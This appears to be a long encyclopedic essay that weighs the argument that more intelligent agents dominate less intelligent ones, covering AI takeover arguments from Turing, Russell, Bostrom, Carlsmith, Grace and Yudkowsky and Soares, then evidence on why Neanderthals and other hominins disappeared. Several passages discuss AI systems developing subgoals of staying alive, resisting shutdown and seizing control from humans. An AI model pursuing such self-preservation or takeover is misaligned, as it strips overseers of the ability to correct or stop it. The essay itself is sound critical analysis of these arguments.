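# Does greater intelligence reliably give power over other agents?

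## The claim that the more intelligent agent wins

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous rest on the premise that greater intelligence gives an agent power over less intelligent agents. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including people, animals, companies and some computer programs. Writers usually support the premise by comparing humans with other animals. Humans are weaker than gorillas, yet gorillas survive only where humans leave them room, and writers on AI commonly attribute this to human intelligence. They reason that if a machine surpassed humans in intelligence as humans surpass gorillas, humans would be in the gorillas' position.

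Some critics, including some AI researchers, doubt that intelligence explains humans' power over other species or that it would give a machine similar power. This dispute is separate from the better-known one about whether AI systems will have harmful goals, since a machine could have harmful goals without the means to achieve them, or be able to overpower everyone but have only harmless goals.

### The argument in steps

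In full, the argument runs:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than those species.
3. The same relation holds between agents in general: the more intelligent gain power over the less intelligent.
4. AI systems may come to exceed humans in intelligence as far as humans exceed other apes.
5. So AI systems that competed with humans would prevail.

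The argument starts from the observation that humans control other species, which is only roughly true, since rats and mosquitoes do well despite considerable efforts against them. It attributes this control to intelligence, a causal explanation of a single history that nobody can rerun with less intelligent humans. It then generalizes from that one history to a law about all agents. The comparison with apes is a forecast about technology. The conclusion applies only to AI systems that compete with humans, and leaves open whether any will.

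### Who has made it

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, concluded in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022) and summarizes the reasoning. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

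In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could come to far surpass human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument gives a reason to expect a very large gap in intelligence, but he did not explain why that would become a gap in power. The proviso about docility suggests that he took this for granted.

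Later writers made the argument by comparing humans with other animals. On the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans are dominant because they have cleverer brains. He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a superintelligent machine. The one advantage he sees for humans is that they get to make the first move.

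Russell named the comparison the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that some ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and he asks how the gorillas feel about it now. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on the same book, uses chimpanzees to answer the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but they still survive "only because we deign to allow it".

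Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the same argument and adds tigers as an example. Earlier in the paper, he credits language and culture with helping humans become dominant. Many minds produced these together, so this explanation differs from one based on individual intelligence.

Hendrycks also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, as saying that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. Talking to The Spectator, Hinton considered Covid as a counterexample but rejected it because the virus harms people but makes no decisions and is not in charge. The only real case he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He attributed this to the mother's wiring, which makes the crying unbearable to her, and noted that the two do not differ so much in intelligence.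 By August 2025 he was using this exception as the basis for a remedy, urging companies to give their AI systems maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

Even if the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent, as Hinton remarks, it doesn't follow that the more intelligent usually control them, because in most pairs neither may control the other. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), gives the example of elephants and gnats. Elephants do not rule gnats, and it is not obvious that they have more control over their surroundings than gnats do.

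Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest version of this claim. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their 2025 book that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that humans lose control of it. In *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they accept the objection that clever people do not run the world, but say that by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. This includes charisma and a soldier's aim, since both come from the brain.

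Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), shares the worry about AI but calls the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans have only limited control over other species, and something other than intelligence might explain the control they have, since a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith thinks it matters more that humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

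His main argument therefore starts from something narrower than intelligence. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which, at an advanced level, confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, and persuasion. The connection between ability and power is thus part of how he defines these systems. Which tasks confer power is still a question of fact, as is whether the power goes to the system that performs them or to its owner.

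### Intelligence, power and dominance

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, model the world, reason and plan across many kinds of problem, measured separately from how much an agent ends up controlling. Carlsmith uses the word in much the same way and explicitly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Russell argues that no single scale of intelligence fits machines, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but replies that houses also differ in many respects and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

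Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, including against the wishes of others. It comes in degrees, and one agent can gain it without another losing it. Grace complains that arguments about AI seem to treat control as a fixed quantity, so that humans must lose whatever machines gain. Grace also finds the word "control" hard to define.

Dominance is lasting control over whether and how other agents live. An organism can survive, multiply and do great damage without it. Humans dominate cattle and gorillas, but arguably not mosquitoes. Covid killed millions of people without dominating anyone, which is the distinction Hinton was trying to make when he withdrew his example. The alarming version of the conclusion about AI is about dominance, because a machine that merely had a good deal of power would be one more strong actor alongside states and large companies.

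### The circularity problem

People who work on AI often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Power is the ability to get what one wants even when others resist, so under this definition the two are almost the same, and the premise that the more intelligent agent wins is true whatever happens in the world. The definition also makes Stalin a candidate for the greatest genius in history, since few people have had their way in so many matters against so much resistance, and it generally ranks heads of government above physicists. Most people plainly have something else in mind when they talk about superintelligence.

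If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the premise could be false. Human society does not seem to support it, since the best reasoners seldom govern and political power rests largely on authority and trust. Defenders of the premise can make it true by definition, but then it predicts nothing about any particular machine. If they mean it as an empirical claim, they need evidence.

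*The Futility of Intelligence*, an online essay, illustrates the difficulty with a cheetah that wins a race. Saying that the cheetah won because it is fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or rivals who were not trying. This explanation works because we can measure the cheetah's speed outside the race. Saying that an agent won because it is intelligent requires an equally independent measure of intelligence, which discussions of AI often don't provide.

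Some writers make the claim true by definition. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose regardless of opposition, so the more intelligent party necessarily wins. The dispute then shifts to whether any machine will be intelligent in that sense, and brilliance at mathematics or programming would no longer count as evidence that one will.

Russell's 2022 essay defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. If one reads these definitions loosely, "intelligence gives us power" is close to a tautology. A stricter reading follows the tradition Russell draws on, in which a rational choice is the best of those open to the agent. On this reading, a prisoner who makes the best of a cell may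 be just as rational as the prison's governor. Intelligence is then distinct from power, because what an agent can achieve depends on its options as well as on how well it chooses among them.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines intelligence by two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition already assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts commuting times but cannot clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good prediction itself requires steering, since anyone who wants to predict the physical world will have to plan and carry out experiments. The reviewer is not persuaded, because a weather model that could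 run experiments would forecast better but still would not control the weather.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Steering can be measured inside a bounded setting. Stockfish, a chess program, steers the board toward checkmate better than any human, and anyone can test this by playing it. But that measurement gives no reason to expect control outside the setting. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves add that nothing a human opponent tries will help "short of turning Stockfish off", and no chess rating accounts for the off switch. Their answer about humans and mice treats charisma, marksmanship and engineering as parts of one package. The point about nerds then loses its force, but the human record can no longer show which part of the package gave humans power.

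The claim that the more intelligent agent wins can be false only if intelligence is measured separately from control. Otherwise, evidence about extinct humans, conquering armies or chess players is irrelevant to it.

### Being able to dominate and wanting to

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the comparison confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a remark that Russell quotes, LeCun sees no reason for AI systems to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people build them in. He traces the drive to dominate to evolution in species with social hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans lack it, though they are very clever, and they are not social animals. LeCun adds that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate, or even the ones who most want to. Politicians and business leaders often employ staff who are smarter than they are,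 and most of those staff have no wish to take over. He expects people to design AI systems to be like such staff.

One reply is that LeCun simply assumes there would be no conflict. Two agents with different goals compete if they need some of the same things to reach them, even if neither enjoys ruling. Some dictators began as a leader's trusted subordinate, and a machine might likewise serve faithfully only as long as doing so brought it more resources and responsibility. Someone who makes this reply can agree with LeCun that money, connections and trust decide many human contests, but add that a machine could have advantages no human has had, such as the ability to copy itself.

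Russell instead argues that the drives will arise without anyone building them in, as subgoals of whatever objective the machine has, because it is hard for a machine to achieve an objective if it has been shut down. Rogelberg reports that Hinton made the same point, saying that any smart agent would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

Grace doubts that this extends to taking over the world. Ruling the universe would presumably help someone looking for romance, but it is so difficult that nobody considers it for that purpose, and the same is true of nearly every human goal. A machine's motive to take over therefore depends partly on how easily it could do so. Very few goals would make domination worth the trouble if it were hard for a more intelligent agent, but many would if it were easy. Ability also matters in LeCun's example, since the contented staff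 member might not get the leader's office even if he wanted it.

### How much the premise claims

People who accept the premise that the more intelligent agent wins may mean quite different things by it. On a weak reading, intelligence helps when other things are equal. If two generals meet on level ground with armies of the same size, the better planner has the better chance. Hardly anyone denies this. Grace accepts it and lists other things that also help: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness, and freedom from discrimination.

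A middle reading is that the more intelligent side usually wins despite a moderate disadvantage. A strong chess player who gives up a knight before the first move will still usually beat a casual player.

On the strong reading, a large enough lead in intelligence overcomes any disadvantage. An AI system confined to one guarded computer, without money, legal rights or a body, would still come to control its keepers if it were intelligent enough. Russell comes close to this position when he compares switching off a superintelligent machine to just putting stones on the right squares to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players.

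Grace says the usual case for AI risk makes an even bolder assumption, that any difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh any difference in initial resources. She knows of no reason to believe this. She also observes that some tasks have a ceiling. No machine can win more often at tic-tac-toe than the best humans do, because a competent player can already force a draw. The assumption holds only if the contests that decide who controls whom leave a lot of room for performance above human level. Grace guesses that they do, but considers the question open.

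Which reading the argument about AI needs depends on how much power the AI systems start with. If people had already put them in charge of factories, budgets and weapons, the weak reading would be enough to show that they were serious rivals. If the systems were confined, the argument would need the strong reading. The comparison with gorillas cannot settle which reading is correct, because humans have greater numbers, weapons and organization as well as better brains.

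The claim is also ambiguous about time. Grace separates two theories of how control grows, using two people called Charlotte and David. In the first, if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even greater share later, as when the rich get richer. Intelligence plays no part in this theory. In the second, if Charlotte has more *intelligence* than David now, she will have a greater share of control later, even if David starts with more. The argument about AI needs the second theory, because humans now hold the land, the power stations, the courts and the off switches, and under the first theory their share of control would tend to grow.

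Both theories could be true, in which case the outcome depends on how fast each agent gains control. In a toy model where control grows like invested money, Charlotte starts with a hundredth of what David has, but because she is cleverer, hers grows 7 percent a year while his grows 2 percent. She draws level after about 96 years, since (1.07/1.02)<sup>96</sup> is roughly 100. If hers grows 4.5 percent instead, she needs about 190 years. The calculation assumes that David, who has nearly all the control at the start, uses none of it to stop her.

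### What evidence can test

The extent and limits of human control over other species are documented. Whether humans owe that control to intelligence is harder to establish, but researchers can investigate it. Other human species with large brains lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* and then disappeared, and researchers can ask whether those species were less intelligent. They can also ask how much an individual human can achieve without what they learn from others.

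The claim about agents in general can be tested against the most evidence, because if it is true, it should hold in cases unrelated to human origins. These include contests between other species, between individual people, and between armies, as well as chess games, where both skill and handicap can be measured numerically.

The expectation that AI will exceed humans as humans exceed apes is a forecast about engineering, and evidence from evolution and warfare doesn't bear on it. Carlsmith gives physical reasons to think such a gap is possible. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and work on about 20 watts. The conclusion that AI systems would prevail carries the uncertainty of all its premises. It also assumes that a pattern found among animals and people holds for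 machines that humans design, own and run on their own hardware.

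## Were the human species that disappeared less intelligent?

*Homo sapiens* is the only surviving hominin, or member of the human branch of the apes. For most of its roughly 300,000 years, other hominins were alive too. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and their sister group the Denisovans, whom scientists know mainly from DNA, lived further east. *Homo erectus* survived on Java. Two species with much smaller brains, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, lived in South Africa and on the Indonesian island of Flores. If all of these disappeared because *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent, that would be unusually strong evidence that greater intelligence reliably gives power over other agents, since the species were alike in so many other ways.

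Extinct species can't take intelligence tests, so researchers often start with brain size, which they can estimate well from a skull. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives estimates for the small-brained species. Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) measured four Neanderthal skulls and compared them with four early *Homo sapiens* skulls and 1,185 living people in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*.

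| Hominin | Last known date | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo naledi* | between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago | 465–610 ml |
| *Homo erectus* on Java | about 110,000 years ago | roughly 1,000–1,250 ml (latest skulls) |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 60,000 to 50,000 years ago | about 420 ml |
| Neanderthals | about 40,000 years ago | average about 1,310 ml |
| Early *Homo sapiens* | (survives) | average about 1,290 ml |
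| Living people | (survives) | average about 1,250 ml |

The averages in the last three rows do not differ significantly, so overall brain size cannot explain why Neanderthals disappeared. If they disappeared because they were less intelligent, the evidence would have to come from differences in how their brains were built or in what they did.

### Reconstructing a brain from a skull

A growing brain moulds the inside of the skull. A cast of that inner surface, called an endocast, shows the brain's size and outer shape but not the sizes of its parts. Kochiyama and colleagues estimated those sizes by deformation mapping. They averaged the scans of the 1,185 living people to make a standard brain and its endocast. For each fossil, they computed how the standard endocast would have to stretch and bend to match the fossil's, applied the same distortion to the standard brain, and measured the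 volumes of 13 regions in the result.

After adjusting for overall brain size, Kochiyama and colleagues found that only the cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, distinguished Neanderthals from both early and living *Homo sapiens*. It was 12.7 percent of the size of the rest of the brain in Neanderthals, compared with 13.5 percent in early *Homo sapiens* and 13.6 percent in living people. The team was surprised that the frontal lobes did not differ. In a large database of living people, those with a bigger cerebellum for their brain size also did somewhat better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. The team concluded that Neanderthals may have been less able to innovate when their surroundings changed, and that this may have helped *Homo sapiens* replace them.

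The link between cerebellum size and test scores is weak. The strongest one reported, with attention and inhibition, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, so cerebellum size accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in those scores. Four skulls is also a very small sample. The Neanderthal brains ranged from 1,018 to 1,486 ml, a spread far wider than any difference between the group averages.

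Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked whether differences of this size are large compared with those among living people. They applied deformation mapping to brain scans from the United States and China, taken from 100 Americans of European ancestry and 100 Han Chinese, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* (2026). In 9 of the 13 regions, these two groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals reportedly differed from the *Homo sapiens* of their time. Researchers generally attach no evolutionary importance to such differences between living populations, and Schoenemann and colleagues argue that, to be consistent, they should treat the Neanderthal differences the same way.

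They also used the differences in anatomy to predict differences in ability. The largest predicted difference was 0.14 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. If *Homo sapiens* had this advantage, a randomly chosen member of the species would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 percent of the time.

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 study, still thinks the gap mattered. In Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (2026), he accepts that interbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance but argues that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. Schoenemann and colleagues reply that Neanderthals vanished fairly soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived, which left little time for a small advantage to build up. But the two species overlapped in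 Europe for at least 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, so a small advantage may have had enough time. If Ogihara is right, the Neanderthals' disappearance supports only the weak reading of the premise, that intelligence helps when other things are equal. Neither side thinks *Homo sapiens* had a large lead, so the case cannot show what a large lead would do.

### What the inside of a skull cannot show

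The gap of 0.14 is a prediction from the volumes of brain regions. The real gap could have been larger, because much of what makes a brain work leaves no mark on bone. Bruner (2026) explains in *Early humans and computational paleoneurology* that an endocast shows the brain's volume and, with luck, some of the folds on its surface. It generally doesn't show deep structures or small changes in how cells are arranged, how regions connect, and which chemical messengers they use. The shape of the skull can also change for reasons unrelated to the brain, such as the position of the face.

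In Scientific American's *Human Brain Gain* (2018), Bruner pointed out another weakness of deformation mapping. The method deforms a modern brain to fit a Neanderthal skull, so it may miss brain changes that occurred in either lineage after the two separated. Kochiyama and colleagues respond that the method works well for turning a chimpanzee's brain into a bonobo's, even though those species separated earlier than Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did. That is reassuring about general anatomy, but it does not rule out a change in wiring. Schoenemann's comparison has the same limitation because it relies on the same reconstructed Neanderthal brains.

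Modern braincases are also visibly rounder than Neanderthal ones, a difference that regional volumes do not capture. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), the braincases of all living people are clearly distinct in shape from a Neanderthal's. Schoenemann's result is compatible with this difference, but nobody has shown that it made Neanderthals much less capable.

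### The search for a gene

DNA can reveal changes in brain development that a skull cannot. The best-known candidate is the gene *TKTL1*, whose modern version differs from the Neanderthal one by one amino acid in the protein it codes for. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) tested both versions in developing mouse and ferret brains and in organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. The modern version, unlike the Neanderthal one, increased the number of a type of stem cell that produces many neurons of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

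This seemed to show directly that *Homo sapiens* grew more neurons. But in *Comment on “Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex”* (2023), Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri showed that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene, and disputed that the gene explains any difference between Neanderthal and modern human brains. In *Response to Comment on “Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex”* (2023), Pinson and colleagues replied that they had known about these carriers, who have no obvious abnormalities. They maintained that the modern version increases neuron production during development, and called its effect on the adult brain "another question".

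Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, studied that question using UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers. They found 62 carriers of the old version of the gene. In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, the size and thickness of the frontal lobes fell mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 people without it. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men who carry the old version have no modern copy to compensate. The team examined the education of nine such men and found that four had a college or university degree.

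With samples this small, the study can rule out a drastic effect but not a modest one. The carriers also have modern versions of nearly all their other genes, unlike Neanderthals. A second variant shows that a single gene can be a misleading guide to the Neanderthal brain. Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo traced a four-letter deletion in the DNA of many living people to Neanderthals. Anthropology.net's *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (2026) reports that carriers have a slightly smaller occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that handles vision, and no measurable difference in intelligence. Yet Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than *Homo sapiens*, the opposite of what this variant would suggest.

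### What Neanderthals did

Behaviour is in some ways better evidence of ability than anatomy. ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Reveal a Surprise About Neanderthal Intelligence* (2026) lists signs that Neanderthals made fire with tools, brewed glue and antibacterial medicines, tailored clothes, dived for shells and produced abstract art, often well before *Homo sapiens* did. Some of these finds could be interpreted differently, but making glue or fitted clothing takes several steps in the right order, and a species that planned poorly probably could not have done it.

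Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge, whose work Kochiyama and colleagues cite, drew the opposite conclusion from the archaeological record. They inferred that Neanderthals had less working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once. But artefacts show what a group did, not the most it could have done. A small, scattered population may invent or keep fewer techniques even if its members are just as clever.

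Archaeologists also disagree about which species made some tools. Excavators at Ranis, in Germany, found a type of stone tool that occurs across central and northwestern Europe, but its makers were uncertain until DNA from bone fragments in the same layers recently showed that they were *Homo sapiens*. *Reconstruction of human dispersal during Aurignacian on pan-European scale* (Shao, Wegener and colleagues, 2024) reports that finds at one site in the Rhône valley point to *Homo sapiens* as the makers of another toolkit, while finds at a second site point to Neanderthals. If specialists cannot tell from the tools which species made them, the tools are poor evidence of a wide gap in ability.

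### *Homo sapiens* also failed

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* left Africa long before replacing the Neanderthals, probably during wet periods when the Sahara and Arabia were easier to cross, most notably around 125,000 years ago. But people outside Africa today trace most of their ancestry to a population that spread about 50,000 years ago, and their DNA has no detectable trace of the earlier migrants.

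Two of the skulls in the 2018 brain study come from this earlier period. They are from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, and are between 90,000 and 135,000 years old. Both individuals already had the relatively large cerebellum that supposedly gave *Homo sapiens* its advantage. But it was not enough for these people to establish a lasting population outside Africa, and Neanderthals were living at Amud, in the same region, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago.

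One group of modern humans failed even after the period between 125,000 and 50,000 years ago, when a defender of the premise could argue that intelligence improved in some invisible way. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, sequenced DNA from six people who lived at Ranis about 45,000 years ago, and from a woman whose skull comes from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. She was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the Ranis individuals, so people at both sites belonged to one population. The researchers estimated that this population had only about 300 breeding adults, based on long stretches of DNA that individuals had inherited in identical copies from both parents. It contributed no detectable ancestry to any later population.

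The Ranis people carried Neanderthal DNA from the same episode of interbreeding as all living non-Africans, which Sümer and colleagues date to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Their ancestors and those of the successful migrants were therefore still one population at that time. That left a few thousand years at most for a difference in inborn intelligence to evolve, which is very little time, so the Ranis people probably died out for other reasons. They were few, had unusually little variety in the genes that help the immune system recognize infections, and lived in a cold region at the edge of their species' range. Nobody knows which of these mattered, or whether Neanderthals contributed.

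Shao and colleagues also count at least two movements of *Homo sapiens* into eastern Europe that led to no significant settlement, for reasons still unknown. The people who did spread across the continent, from about 43,000 years ago, made a toolkit that archaeologists call the Aurignacian. In the researchers' simulation, this population reached about 60,000 within a few thousand years.

### A wider range of habitats

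If the same species failed and then succeeded, something other than its basic mental abilities may have changed. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (2025), Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues looked for such a change in Africa. They matched each of 479 dated layers from archaeological sites, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, to a reconstruction of its climate and vegetation. Then they compared two statistical models. The first assumed that people preferred the same conditions throughout, so the places they lived changed only when the climate did. The second allowed their preferences to change too.

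Older sites are less likely to survive, which could make early humans look more restricted than they were. To correct for this, the researchers drew 100 random samples with sites spread evenly over time. The model with changing preferences did better in 91 of them. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used forests and deserts they had rarely occupied before. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the successful migration out of Africa began. Hallett and colleagues argue that people who could already live in both rainforest and desert were better prepared for unfamiliar places in Eurasia.

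It is unclear why people became so adaptable. Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single invention or a sudden gain in cognitive capacity caused the change, because complex weapons and symbolic objects appear in Africa well before the expansion, and large cumulative changes in technology come after it. They mention that controlled burning, water storage and a broader diet may have contributed, probably in a few regional cultures rather than across the continent. Contact between groups may have increased as people moved between habitats.

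Adapting to new surroundings is what intelligence is for, and a less intelligent species might never have managed it. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for more than 200,000 years before the expansion began, so intelligence was at most one of the requirements. Hallett's data also cover only *Homo sapiens* in Africa, so they cannot show that Neanderthals, who had lived through several ice ages, were less adaptable.

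### How long small brains lasted

The small-brained hominins allow a comparison across a much wider gap in brain size. *Homo naledi* had a brain of 465 to 610 ml, less than half the size of a modern human's and within the range of hominins that lived more than a million years earlier. Yet it was alive at some point between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, around the time of the earliest *Homo sapiens*. *Homo floresiensis* had an even smaller brain and was probably alive within the last 60,000 years.

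*Paranthropus*, a group of hominins with huge jaws and brains of around 500 ml, lived in Africa from about 2.7 million to about 1 million years ago, more than five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far. For most of that time it shared the continent, and sometimes the same landscapes, with larger-brained members of the genus *Homo*. If larger brains quickly gave hominins control over their smaller-brained relatives, *Paranthropus* should have disappeared much sooner.

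However, a species can survive for a long time without dominating others. *Homo floresiensis* lived on an island, where it may have met no larger-brained hominin until near the end of its existence, and *Paranthropus* seems to have lived partly on tough plants that *Homo* had less use for. These species show that small-brained hominins could survive for a very long time alongside bigger-brained ones, but not what would have happened if both had needed the same resources.

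A small brain does not prove low intelligence either. Cofran and colleagues report that the frontal lobes of *Homo naledi* were folded more like those of humans than those of apes. They also take geological evidence to suggest that the species carried its dead deep into a dark cave, though the stronger claim that it buried them is controversial. Comparisons of living primates give mixed results. In some studies, absolute brain size predicts performance on problem-solving tests fairly well, but in another, small-brained lemurs did as well as larger-brained monkeys and apes on many tasks.

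### How much one survivor can prove

Small-brained hominins lasted a long time, but all of them are now extinct, and the only surviving hominin species, ours, has one of the largest brains. We would expect this if greater intelligence reliably gave power over other agents. If intelligence made no difference, at least one small-brained species might still be living on an island or in a forest.

This evidence supports the premise only weakly. About 110,000 years ago, at least five kinds of hominin were alive. *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and Denisovans had large brains, and *Homo erectus* and *Homo floresiensis* had smaller ones. Suppose exactly one of the five was going to survive. If chance alone picked the survivor, it would have a large brain three times out of five. If a large brain was essential to survival, it would have one every time. Someone who had thought these two explanations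 equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the second from 50 percent to about 63 percent (1 divided by 1.6).

Even this calculation slightly overstates the case for the premise. The large-brained hominins were spread over continents and *Homo floresiensis* lived on one island, so they would not have been equally likely to die out by chance. We could also only be asking this question if a large-brained species had survived. Competition with *Homo sapiens* also cannot explain all the extinctions. *Paranthropus* disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* existed, and the last known *Homo erectus* fossils on Java are older than any firm evidence of *Homo sapiens* there. Of the small-brained species, only *Homo floresiensis* vanished at about the time *Homo sapiens* reached its region, and no site has yielded evidence of the two together.

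*Homo sapiens* certainly met Neanderthals, since the two interbred, and their brains were the same size. Slightly greater intelligence in *Homo sapiens* could explain why Neanderthals disappeared, but so could larger numbers, wider contacts between groups, or experience of more kinds of habitat, and the evidence fits each equally well. *Homo sapiens* is also the only hominin with a proper chin, and because only one species survived, we cannot tell which of its distinctive traits made the difference.

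## How one human population could replace another

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) compared archaeological sites with simulated climates and concluded that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* exploited similar niches. Ecologists doubt that two such populations can live together indefinitely. When one disappears because the other uses the same resources more successfully, they call it competitive exclusion. In several mathematical models, Neanderthals disappear even when *Homo sapiens* has no advantage at all, so their disappearance alone does not show that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent.

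All of these models depend on how many Neanderthals there were, which nobody knows precisely. Researchers use genetic diversity to estimate the effective population size, meaning the number of breeding adults in an idealized population that would lose diversity at the same rate. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, cite genetic estimates of no more than 3,000 to 3,900 for most of the Neanderthals' last 400,000 years. The number of people alive at one time was larger, perhaps 5,000 to 70,000 across Europe and Asia. *Homo sapiens* was probably more numerous, but it is unclear why.

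### Replacement by chance

In a neutral model, neither population has an advantage, so numbers, migration and chance decide the outcome. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, built one with two regions. Africa starts with only *Homo sapiens*, and Europe (including the Levant) starts with only Neanderthals. Each region has room for a fixed number of bands. At every step, a random band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region takes over its territory. Occasionally, a band in Africa sends an offshoot to Europe, where it competes for the next vacant territory. A band's species doesn't affect its chance of dying out or spreading.

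Under these rules the Neanderthal share of Europe's population drifts up and down. If it reaches 100 percent, later migrants from Africa can lower it again, but if it reaches zero it stays there, because no Neanderthals live anywhere else. A gambler playing fair games against an opponent who can always borrow more money will eventually go broke for the same reason. So as long as migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear, however rare the migrants are and whichever population is larger.

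The number of bands determines how long this takes. Suppose Europe has room for N bands. Each migrant band has a 1 in N chance of getting a vacant territory, so about N arrive for each one that settles. A settled band is one of N equally matched bands, so its descendants have a 1 in N chance of eventually holding the whole continent. It therefore takes about N<sup>2</sup> arrivals before one founds the population that takes over. That is about 10,000 arrivals if there are 100 bands, and about 40,000 if there are 200.

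The number of single replacements needed grows with the square of the number of bands. But a continent with twice as many bands also has twice as many dying out each year, so the process takes only about twice as many years.

Kolodny and Feldman compared the overlap between the two species in their simulations with a real overlap of 12,000 years. They rejected the model wherever the real overlap would fall among the shortest 5 percent of simulated ones. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject it only if a territory had a 5 percent chance or less of changing hands per 25-year generation, or about once in 500 years. At that rate, each territory would have changed hands only about 24 times in 12,000 years, and drift rarely leads to complete replacement that soon. Among recent traditional peoples, the rate is between 2 and 30 percent per generation, although those figures come from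 much larger groups, most of them settled farmers.

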